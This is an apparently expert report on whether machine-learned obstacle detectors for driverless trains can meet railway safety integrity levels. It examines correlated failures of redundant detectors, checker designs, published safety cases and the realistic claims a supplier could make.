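Multiplying the probabilities of dependent events can greatly underestimate the probability that they all happen. Braband and Schäbe's budget does not have this problem because it adds probabilities, and the sum is never lower than the probability that at least one of the events happens, even if they are dependent.

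### Why separate development is not enough

Having two teams build their detectors without any contact, the obvious way to reduce β, does not make the failures independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that this is true even of ordinary programs, because some inputs are harder than others and every team is more likely to get the hard ones wrong.

For an encounter *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a detector from a given development process will miss the obstacle. The average of *d*(*x*) over the operating profile is *p*. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their detectors miss *x* is *d*(*x*)². Averaged over all encounters, the pair's miss probability is

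$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(x)^2\big]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(d(x)\big)$$

The variance is zero only if every encounter is equally hard. Otherwise the pair does worse than *p*² on average.

Take the earlier figures for snow, where a detector misses 5% of obstacles in the 1% of encounters that happen in snow and 0.05% in the rest. Two separately built detectors of this kind would both miss

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

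of encounters, or about 25 times as many as independence predicts. The teams need not share any data or code for this to happen.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, and *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their version to neural networks. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the pair's average miss probability is

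$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_A(x)\,d_B(x)\big]=p_A\,p_B+\mathrm{Cov}\big(d_A(x),d_B(x)\big)$$

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer obstacles than independent detectors would. For example, if detector B used radar, it might miss nothing in snow but about 0.1% of obstacles in other weather. It and the camera detector would then both miss the obstacle in about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, half the rate expected if they failed independently.

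The 2023 paper goes too far when it concludes that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. If detector B missed 2% of obstacles in snow and fewer elsewhere, its difficulty function would differ from A's, but both would still miss more obstacles in snow.

These formulas average over all the detectors the teams might have built. For two particular frozen detectors, the set of encounters that both miss is fixed, and it may be larger or smaller than the average.

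Experiments with ordinary programs support the theory. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than independence predicted. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on the same million inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, where independence predicted about 115. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

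A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the average of 387, and voting easily removes such outliers. Voting is much less effective against shared mistakes. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one.

### Six channels on a freight train

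Gleirscher and colleagues made a detailed attempt to multiply miss probabilities in their analysis of driverless freight trains. They associated their limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with SIL 3, reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

The design's basic unit is a module with two channels. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although the design also allows two differently trained networks. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and raises an error if the two disagree for long.

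They concluded from published results that neither type of channel currently has a miss probability below 2%. For their example, they assumed a miss probability of 4% for each channel and two obstacles or periods of degraded images every 24 hours.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels of a module miss | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Hazard rate with one module | 0.0016 × 2/24 per hour | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
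| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

(The 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, which does not match its own inputs. Peleska and colleagues give the figure in the table in their revised version of the analysis.)

The rate for one module is more than 1,000 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three modules with another voter, which stops the train unless all three agree. An obstacle then goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. The resulting rate is about 1/300 of the limit, and they conclude that such a system could be adequately safe with cameras alone.

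The analysis also included faults in the sensors, communication links and voters, but these hardly affected the result. A module's failure probability was essentially the product of its two channels' miss probabilities.

### How much overlap would spoil the result?

The SIL 3 conclusion depends on all six channels missing obstacles independently. At two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. Each channel alone would miss about 33,000 of those 830,000. If the other five channels also missed one of those 33,000, the system would be at its limit. If all six channels shared a tenth of their misses, the hazard rate would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 3,000 times the limit.

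Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for independence. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. The testers apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, to the two sets of pixels. If they find an association, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

This test does not measure whether the channels miss the same obstacles. Two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark tarpaulin. Two good channels might also fail the test, because they should often rely on the same pixels, the ones that show the obstacle.

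The test also compares only the two channels within a module. Between modules, the analysis assumes independence because the networks were trained differently and the conventional channels use different recognition software.

Gleirscher and colleagues treat bad weather as a common cause. They expect at least one camera to detect thick fog or a sandstorm, because the images lose all recognisable shapes or turn into noise, and the train would then stop. But six cameras could have trouble long before the images got that bad. A program that checks for fog would not flag an image of a person in a grey cape at dusk.

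They acknowledge that EN 50129 lets suppliers cite redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against failures from imperfect training. This restriction seems sensible for misclassifications, because even a small overlap between the two channels' errors would use up the margin.

Another drawback is that a false alarm from any one channel can stop the train. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels might allow a majority vote among the three modules instead. At a miss probability of 4% per channel, a majority vote would give about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is above the limit. The miss probability would have to fall to about 2.5% to meet the limit, and even then only if the channels fail independently.

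### Do separately trained networks make the same mistakes?

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. They measured how often two detectors were wrong about the same object, counting both misses and false alarms. They also reported how often at least one of the two was wrong, which can be used to calculate the largest overlap possible if their errors were independent.

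| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence would allow |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

YOLOv8n was wrong about 19.4% of the time. In those cases, YOLOv5n, a close relative, was also wrong roughly four-fifths of the time, and FCOS, which has a different design, was wrong about two-fifths of the time. FCOS and SSD had the smallest overlap in errors of the 21 pairs, but it was still nearly twice what it would be if their errors were independent.

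Adding detectors helped, but much less than if their errors were independent. Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4% of objects, whereas five independent ones with similar error rates would all be wrong on about 0.03%. Giving one detector several cameras was less effective than using different detectors. YOLOv8n with five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart, had about the same rate of uncorrected errors (9.7%) as two different detectors with one camera (9.6%).

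These error rates are far higher than one in 1,000 and are per image rather than per encounter, so they can't be used to estimate β for a railway detector. But they show that using different network designs does not make errors independent.

Earlier experiments on simpler tasks gave the same result. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) trained two versions of a network to read handwritten digits. The two versions misread 0.42% and 0.49% of the test images, and both gave the same wrong answer on 0.21%. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread only about 0.002% of the images, a hundredth as many.

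Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, went further and varied the training data, network design and initial weights together. Even their most diverse networks had an error correlation of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks are wrong on exactly the same images. For two detectors with equal miss probability *p* and correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

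$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 10⁻³ and ρ = 0.6, the pair in the running example would miss about 6 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. The second detector would catch only 40% of what the first one misses. The correlation could well be different at such a low miss rate, though not obviously lower.

Some evidence from other models suggests it could be higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong. A possible reason, based on the difficulty function, is that as developers eliminate the easy mistakes, the remaining ones are increasingly on inputs that are hard for all models.

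Different pedestrian detectors can have trouble with the same inputs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several pedestrian-specific detectors missed people significantly more often when they stood with their legs together. The detectors also did worse when something hid part of the person, especially the lower body. A track worker standing still behind a low wall could therefore be hard for both detectors on a train to detect, even if different companies supplied them.

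### Which differences reduce the overlap?

ISO/IEC recommend combining redundancy with diversity and list many ways to do it, such as using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware or types of AI, or formulating the problem differently. The list does not show how much each one helps, but the causes of misses give some indication.

Training with a different seed can change which misses occur by chance, but it cannot fix misses caused by images that nobody collected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two language models that graded answers and differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This result fits the idea that a new seed leaves most of the shared causes of error in place, although the models were not image detectors.

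Separate training data and labelling rules can help when one team labelled the crouching workers as "clear" and the other labelled them correctly, but they do not help if both teams filmed only in summer. Having one team deliberately collect the snow, dusk and night images that the other lacks might be more useful than keeping the teams apart.

Developers can also train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero this way, but the individual networks became less accurate. Low correlation is not useful by itself, since a detector that guesses at random also makes errors unrelated to those of a good one.

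Using a different kind of sensor in each channel probably helps most, because it can change which obstacles are hard to detect. Darkness, for example, greatly affects an ordinary camera but not a radar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared pedestrian detectors that use cameras with ones that use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Distance affected the camera detectors more, while the pedestrian's speed and other attributes affected the lidar detectors more. But both kinds did worse when something partly hid the pedestrian.

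Gottschalk and colleagues also found that using different sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently than the other methods, but not enough to justify multiplication. They simulated the sensors as views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, so a real camera and radar might reduce it further.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a less obvious common cause of failure. To combine data from a camera and a radar, a computer needs the exact direction in which each one points. If this calibration is wrong, the two sensors may place the same obstacle in different positions even though each appears to work correctly. On a railway, such an error could make the system place an obstacle on the neighbouring track.

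Some designers have relied on sensor diversity without measuring it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) set a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour and assumed a limited form of independence between camera, radar and lidar. It acknowledged that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but argued that the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report nonexistent ones. This is plausible, but lidar can also miss obstacles in thick fog.

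### What would prove independence?

Testers would need far fewer encounters if they could assume that two detectors miss independently. To show directly that the pair misses no more than one encounter in a million, they need about three million encounters without a joint miss, at 95% confidence. With independence, they would only have to show that each detector misses no more than one in 1,000, which, by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, takes about 3,700 encounters per detector without a miss.

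However, proving independence would take as much testing as assuming it avoids. If the detectors are independent, detector B misses only one in 1,000 of the obstacles that detector A misses. To show this, the testers would need about 3,000 obstacles that A missed, and B would have to detect all of them. A misses only one obstacle per 1,000 encounters, so the testers would again need three million encounters.

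The testers could make a more modest claim with less testing. If A misses 30 obstacles and B detects them all, they can be 95% confident that B shares no more than about 10% of A's misses. That would take about 30,000 encounters and support a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour for the pair. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300,000 encounters and support a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. In both cases, the testers could get the same result by treating the pair as one detector and counting its misses, without making any claim about independence.

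Evidence against independence is much easier to find. In 10,000 encounters, two independent detectors would have only about a 1% chance of a joint miss, so a single joint miss would be a good reason to stop multiplying their miss rates. Testers can also search for obstacles that A misses, for example by staging encounters at dusk, and then test B on the same obstacles. If B misses many of them, the developers have found a common cause. If B detects them all, the result applies only to the kinds of obstacle that the testers thought to stage.

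ISO/IEC allow an analytical argument, based on verification and validation and supported by simulation, that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Such an argument can be convincing for a particular cause. A radar does not need visible light, so darkness cannot make the radar and the camera fail together. But the supplier would have to make a similar argument for every cause that could affect both detectors, including causes nobody has thought of.

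## What safety integrity level can be claimed for a function that uses a learned detector?

A second detector can establish which SIL the train's obstacle detection can have only if the supplier can show that the two detectors rarely miss the same obstacles. Suppliers and researchers have therefore tried other ways to justify a learned detector. Some lower the requirements on the detector or check it with a conventional program, while others argue that the detector itself is safe enough.

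How the supplier classifies a missed obstacle determines what a SIL claim must include. Under every classification, the hardware must meet its failure-rate target and the conventional software must comply with the measures for the SIL, so the table covers only the trained network.

| Classification of a missed obstacle | What a SIL claim needs for the trained network | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
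| Systematic failure | Development measures suited to the SIL, and a justification for using machine learning against the advice in EN 50716 | How often the detector misses obstacles |
| Random failure | A miss rate that stays within the TFFR when added to the hardware rate | That the developers have looked for blind spots and fixed the avoidable ones |
| Functional insufficiency | A search for triggering conditions, and a remaining risk below a limit set in advance | Which SIL the result corresponds to, since no railway table converts it |

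To claim a SIL under EN 50129, a supplier must apply the development measures required for that SIL as well as meet the TFFR. Suppose the TFFR is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the detector misses obstacles at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but nobody checked the labels on the training images and the engineer who designed the system also validated it. The supplier can't claim SIL 1, even though the detector meets the TFFR.

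Following good procedures does not establish a performance figure either. Two teams could follow the same rules for collecting images, checking labels and reviewing code equally well, and end up with one detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 and another that misses one in 50. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, the second detector would miss 2 × 10⁻⁵ obstacles per hour, which is above even the SIL 1 band.

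### Does the function need a SIL at all?

If a risk analysis shows that a function's failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, the function needs no SIL. This argument is strongest when a driver is on board. In August 2025, Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and Siemens Mobility began a year-long trial of an obstacle detection system meant to help the crew of a Zurich commuter train, according to Railway Supply's *swiss rail tests obstacle detection system for safety* (2025). As long as the driver keeps watching the track and decides when to brake, a missed obstacle should leave the train about as safe as it was without the detector.

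The weakness is that the driver may come to rely on the system. Boucault and colleagues point out that an operator can question what such a system reports, but has no report to question when it misses something.

Suppose a driver working alone overlooks one visible obstacle in 100. With a detector, the driver brakes at every alarm but watches less closely, and overlooks one in ten of the obstacles that the detector misses. If the detector misses one in 1,000, the two together miss one in 10,000. But if it misses one in five, they miss one in 50, twice as many as the driver alone. The supplier therefore needs evidence about the miss rate even for a detector without a SIL.

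On a driverless train, nobody is watching the track, so the argument mostly fails. Grading the detector as needing no SIL would not make it harmless, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives a similar warning about comparable components in cars. The supplier would have to show that something else usually prevents the accident.

### Counting the barriers that already exist

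A railway has many protections that could prevent an accident after one function fails. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from the EU's railway research partnership Europe's Rail, counts these protections for driverless trains (ATO stands for automatic train operation). The analysts came from manufacturers and railways, including Hitachi, Siemens and SBB.

The analysts asked what would happen if each output of the software that would replace the driver were missing, wrong, early or late. They first assigned each potentially fatal failure the limit from the European risk regulation, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour depending on how many people it could kill. They then relaxed the limit if independent barriers would often prevent the harm. For example, if the software fails to apply the holding brake in a station, the train may roll and injure passengers, but only if the track slopes.

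These are some of the final limits, with the SILs that follow from them:

| Function | Final TFFR, per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Emulate the driver's actions | 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Switch off the check on the driver's alertness | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| Choose an evaluated reaction to an incident | 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| Command and supervise the horn | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
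| Monitor the fire alarm | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |

The designers had assumed that the driving module, which controls traction, brakes and doors, would need only basic integrity. This would have let them use the same module on trains with a driver. The analysts could not confirm the assumption, because regulating traction and braking required SIL 2 and opening the doors required SIL 4. They suggested adding more barriers or having another module, developed to a higher integrity level, supervise the driving module.

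This approach is weak because it relies on barriers that may not exist or work without a driver. Many of the barriers Europe's Rail lists are only proposals, and others come from rules written for trains with drivers. For example, when a passenger pulls the alarm today, the driver has ten seconds to acknowledge it before the train brakes. Without a driver to acknowledge the alarm, the same rule could stop a burning train in a tunnel.

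None of the levels in the table applies directly to the obstacle detector, because the analysts left perception to a separate study. But they also write that detection and reaction are hard to separate, since one safety function may need both. If the limit of 10⁻⁷ for reacting to an incident had to cover detection too, the detector in the running example would exceed it tenfold. (The specification also gives the train "reflexive" reactions, which may include emergency braking for an obstacle, but the list of final limits has no entry for them.)

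A good barrier against a missed obstacle is hard to find. Automatic train protection stops a train that goes too fast or passes the point it is allowed to reach, but it doesn't detect fallen trees. For people on the track, a supplier might count their chance of getting out of the way as a barrier. If nine out of ten people step aside in time, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 10⁻⁶ missed people per hour, which is about what the detector achieves.

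However, that barrier is not independent of the detector, because thick fog delays both the camera's clear view of the person and the person's view of the train. The supplier must also avoid counting the same protection twice. If the train meets only one obstacle per 1,000 hours because of a fence, the calculation already includes the fence, and the supplier cannot use it again to relax the limit.

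### Giving the SIL to a checker

A supplier could also leave the detector without a SIL and have a simpler, conventional program check its output. In CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety depends only on this program, so nobody has to justify the network.

It is not obvious how such a program could catch a missed obstacle. If the detector reports a tree, the program can check that part of the image and confirm or reject the report. But if the detector reports "clear", the program would have to search the whole image for obstacles, which is the task developers adopted machine learning to do.

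Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes a proof of concept that avoids this problem by reversing the task. Henon works for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Instead of looking for obstacles, the network looks for free track and has to provide evidence that the checker can test:

1. The network marks the path of the track in an image from one camera.
2. The checker looks for rails along both sides of that path in an image from a second camera.
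3. It checks that the two lines are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, the standard distance between rails, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway.
4. It calculates how far the verified path extends and gives the train that distance, or zero if it could not verify any track.

If the network makes a mistake, the checker should reject the path and the train should stop. The developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game, and its accuracy was about 90%. Errors at that rate would cause many unnecessary stops, but a wrong path is not dangerous as long as the checker rejects it.

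The safety argument is that the free distance given to the train never exceeds the real one. This requires correct geometry, correct code and reliable hardware, all of which railway engineers know how to demonstrate. It also requires that any path that passes the checks is free. Henon's reason for believing this is that nothing except free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart.

This seems to be wrong for small obstacles. Suppose the camera is 2.5 metres above the middle of a straight, level track, and a box half a metre high and wide lies between the rails. The line of sight over the top of the box reaches the ground 25% farther from the camera than the box is. At that point the strip of ground hidden by the box is about 63 cm wide, much less than the distance between the rails, so the checker would find both rails unbroken. It could miss a person lying lengthwise between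 the rails in the same way, or a branch hanging over the track at cab height.

Henon presents the system as a proof of concept rather than a product. A fuller version could check the space between and above the rails, but the checker would then have to distinguish harmless things, such as weeds and shadows, from dangerous ones, and would start to resemble an obstacle detector. Henon concludes that the method works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Identifying rails is such a problem, but verifying that the track is clear may be no easier than detecting obstacles.

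In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested two checkers for another railway task, reading signals in a shunting yard. One was a conventional vision program that confirmed or rejected each signal the network reported. The other used a map of known signal positions and stopped the train if the network failed to find a signal shown on the map. They ran 500 simulations of each arrangement with a real trained network.

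With neither protection, every run was safe, but only because false detections of stop signals halted the train almost immediately. The vision program alone removed all the false detections but also rejected some correct ones, including stop signals, and only 63.2% of runs ended without a dangerous situation. With the map alone, 82.8% of runs were safe, compared with 63.0% when both protections were used.

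Gruteser and colleagues traced part of the danger to signals that changed. If the network had correctly read a signal as "proceed" and the signal then returned to "stop", the map no longer protected the train, and a missed detection could let the train pass the stop signal. These percentages come from a simple simulation with an imperfect network, so they don't predict how a real train would perform, but they show that a checker can add to the danger when it wrongly rejects a correct warning.

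Signals have fixed positions, so comparing detections with the map could reveal some missed signals. An obstacle detector cannot be checked this way because the locations of obstacles such as fallen trees are not known in advance.

### Using a different standard for the detector

Peleska and colleagues propose applying different standards to different parts of the train's control system. They use machine learning only for perception, the step that turns camera data into a report such as "obstacle ahead". The train's reactions to that report follow fixed rules, so a supplier can develop and assess the software for them under the existing railway standards. For the detector, the supplier would use UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, and ISO 21448.

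UL 4600 suits this purpose because it addresses the whole autonomous system, including matters that the railway standards leave to a human driver. Its checklists and examples are mostly about cars, but it is meant for any autonomous product, with revised checklists if necessary. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, who made an earlier version of the proposal, argued that removing the restrictions on AI from the railway standards would not be enough, because those standards would still omit essential features of autonomous systems.

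Peleska and colleagues conclude that driverless freight trains and metros could be certified in this way, even on open tracks, but they consider it infeasible for high-speed passenger trains. They call the analysis a thought experiment, and no authority has tested the conclusion on a real application.

UL 4600 gives no numerical targets linked to SILs. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore took their SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour from earlier risk analyses, and expected that future railway standards would not set a stricter one. Their claim to meet that limit depends on six detection channels missing obstacles independently of one another, and Gleirscher and colleagues have not shown this independence.

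They also propose a way to test the network with image classes derived from its internal structure. Testers draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has come up at least once. If class *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and there are ℓ classes, the expected number of draws is

$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1-e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

With 100 equally common classes, this comes to about 520 images. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again.

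Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to counting misses, because counting needs a very large sample to establish a small miss probability. But covering every known class once does not remove that need. If all 520 images fitted a class, the testers could be 95% confident only that the network misses fewer than about 0.6% of such images. Supporting a miss probability of one in 1,000 would take about six such runs, and the result would still be per image rather than per encounter.

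The resulting SIL claim also has a gap. A function's SIL has to cover everything the function depends on, including the detector. The supplier can show that the brakes and the conventional software meet a SIL under the railway standards, but for the detector it would have a safety argument under a standard that does not assign SILs. The railway's assessor would have to decide whether the two kinds of evidence together justify SIL 3, and neither set of standards contains a rule for that decision.

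### Making the argument for the network directly

The members of safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains, tried to argue that the learned detector itself is safe enough. They wrote a structured safety case, which divides that claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy et al., 2026) lists the project's main strands as an analysis of the standards, a safety architecture, a virtual test field and a concept for demonstrating safety.

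*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) gives the project's target as a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the detector may miss one obstacle in 100. The project chose this target because the system should be as good overall as a human driver. It used a probability per encounter rather than an hourly rate because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

The target looks modest when converted to the railway table. At one encounter per 1,000 hours,

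10⁻² misses per encounter × 10⁻³ encounters per hour = 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour

which falls under basic integrity. The detector in the running example is ten times better than this. But Thomas and Conrad cite a 2023 risk analysis by Braband and others that set levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected automated driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles would reach the SIL 3 band only if the train met fewer than one obstacle per 100,000 hours.

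Comparing the detector with a driver is also difficult. Thomas and Conrad report a study in which drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. A detector that finds 99% of obstacles would not necessarily avoid 99% of collisions. If a car drives onto a level crossing 200 metres ahead of a train that needs 700 metres to stop, the train will hit the car even if the detector reports it correctly.

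The project based its argument on five kinds of evidence:

- a development process adapted to perception
- different sensors and algorithms that back each other up
- some understanding of why the network gives its answers
- tests with real and simulated data
- monitoring in service

Strength in one area was supposed to make up for weakness in another. This is sensible, but there is no agreed rule for how many extra tests make up for a poor understanding of the network.

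One method used in the work on understanding measures how strongly a concept that people recognise, such as "human on rail", influences the network's output. The network had learned both "human on rail" and "vehicle on rail", but their scores were identical. The project took this to mean that the network was responding to what the two scenes have in common. That might be useful if the common feature is a large object in the way, but less so if it is only the rails. Zeller adds that no clear guidelines exist for interpreting such scores or choosing a threshold.

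For monitoring, the project tested a program that flags objects unlike those the developers had specified. It found a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was in the specification. A train could slow down when the program flags an object, which might protect it from a dark tarpaulin that the detector does not recognise. However, the program can have difficulty distinguishing an unknown object from the background, so a tarpaulin on dark ballast may be hard for it to detect too.

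Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how far the safety case got. The project had listed 22 concerns about machine learning, from wrong labels to unsuitable hardware, and wanted to show that each one was under control. For 17 of them, it found suitable methods or documentation. It dismissed one, a change in what counts as an obstacle, on the grounds that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. It could not demonstrate that the other four were under control:

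| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Simulated images differ from real ones | A convincing way to show that the difference does not matter |
| The detector is unreliable in unusual cases | A way to find those cases, and a reliable monitor for situations outside the training data |
| The detector's uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Conditions change after release | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |

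These are serious gaps. If nobody can show that the simulated images are realistic enough, the virtual test field provides little evidence of a low miss rate. Errors in unusual cases, such as the person in the grey cape at dusk, are the most likely to remain after the developers fix the common ones.

Even the 17 other concerns involve judgement. The project wanted a measurable requirement for each, but Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the effect of some concerns on train safety may be unclear, so experts have to choose the threshold. As a trial of the method, an assessor examined an example safety case that covered only certain functions and aspects of AI. The assessor did not approve a detector. Zeller says the standards contain no generally accepted "recipe" for an AI system to fulfil a SIL.

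### Can the standards' demonstration be applied at all?

Sceptics think the lack of a method is more than a temporary gap. Henon calls the usual safety demonstration "difficult (impossible ?)" to apply to machine learning. Under the railway standards, engineers are expected to know how they built a system and to match each piece of software to a detailed specification. Nobody knows in advance what rules a network will learn in training, so systematic errors always remain possible.

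The last point is also true of conventional software. Thomas and Conrad agree that engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, but they think tests can meet some of the standards' verification requirements. So the sceptics are right that a supplier cannot simply apply EN 50716 to the weights, but this doesn't rule out a different demonstration with the same purpose.

Thomas and Conrad expect that good measures could bring a single learned component to something like basic integrity, or perhaps SIL 1. Most safety-critical functions need more than that, so the rest of the system would have to make up the difference. Their estimate seems reasonable, though they give no calculation or completed safety case to support it.

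### Has any authority approved one?

No railway authority appears to have approved a learned obstacle or signal detector with a SIL by late 2026. An unpublished approval is possible, but the available evidence suggests that these detectors are still in trials and research.

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, when Kobe and Lille opened their first lines. They are not counterexamples, because they use special equipment on the track as well as on the train, and barriers usually keep people and objects away. Zeller's 2025 overview of railway automation lists only research and development, and no products, for driverless trains in open surroundings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI was used only for functions that were not safety-critical.

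One of the more advanced trials tested a driverless train that parks itself in sidings. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports that the train's learned detector correctly identified people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, and found the most relevant obstacles in the operational tests. Most of its misses were in distant or crowded scenes. The train's stereo camera measured distances to within about 10% at up to 100 metres, which may be enough at parking speed but not for a train that needs 700 metres to stop. The trial took place under controlled conditions in which everything was expected to go well, and the developers rate the technology as a field prototype.

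A SIL in a product description may apply to something other than the detector. Lynx's *AI-Powered Collision Avoidance* describes a railway package that combines obstacle detection with an operating system and development tools that meet SIL 4 requirements. A reliable operating system is useful because a crash could disable the detector. But a detector can run on a SIL 4 operating system without any software faults and still miss one obstacle in ten.

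### What the supplier could write

For the detector in the running example, the supplier could try to claim SIL 1 for obstacle detection as a whole if the TFFR were 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The measured rate would meet that target, but the supplier would have to justify using machine learning despite CENELEC's advice against it. The assessor would also have to accept that the checks on the images, labels and training were as rigorous as SIL 1 requires, although there is no published table to compare them with and apparently no earlier approval to follow.

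A more modest claim would be easier to defend. It should include what Boucault and colleagues call the area of use, meaning the speeds, light, weather and other conditions in which the system may operate. The supplier could write:

> The detector missed 10 obstacles in 10,000 independent, representative encounters on this line, at up to 80 km/h and in the conditions listed in the safety case. We are 95% confident that it misses no more than 1.7 in 1,000. If the train meets no more than one obstacle per 1,000 operating hours, this gives at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour. The total, including hardware failures, is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hardware and the conventional software meet the requirements for SIL 1. We do not claim a SIL for the trained network or for obstacle detection as a whole. The train must not run without a driver outside the listed conditions, and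 the operator must check every year that obstacles have not become more frequent.

Each part of this claim is something that an assessor can check, and the supplier would have to withdraw it if the line, the weights or the number of obstacles changed. By contrast, the supplier could not defend this:

> Our obstacle detector is 99.9% reliable, which makes it SIL 2. It runs on a SIL 4 operating system, and a second detector raises the complete system to SIL 4.

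The 99.9% figure matches SIL 2 only in the low-demand bands, which the railway standards do not use. The operating system's SIL does not cover the network's weights. Adding a second detector would justify SIL 4 only if the two detectors almost never missed the same obstacle and the development measures also met SIL 4.
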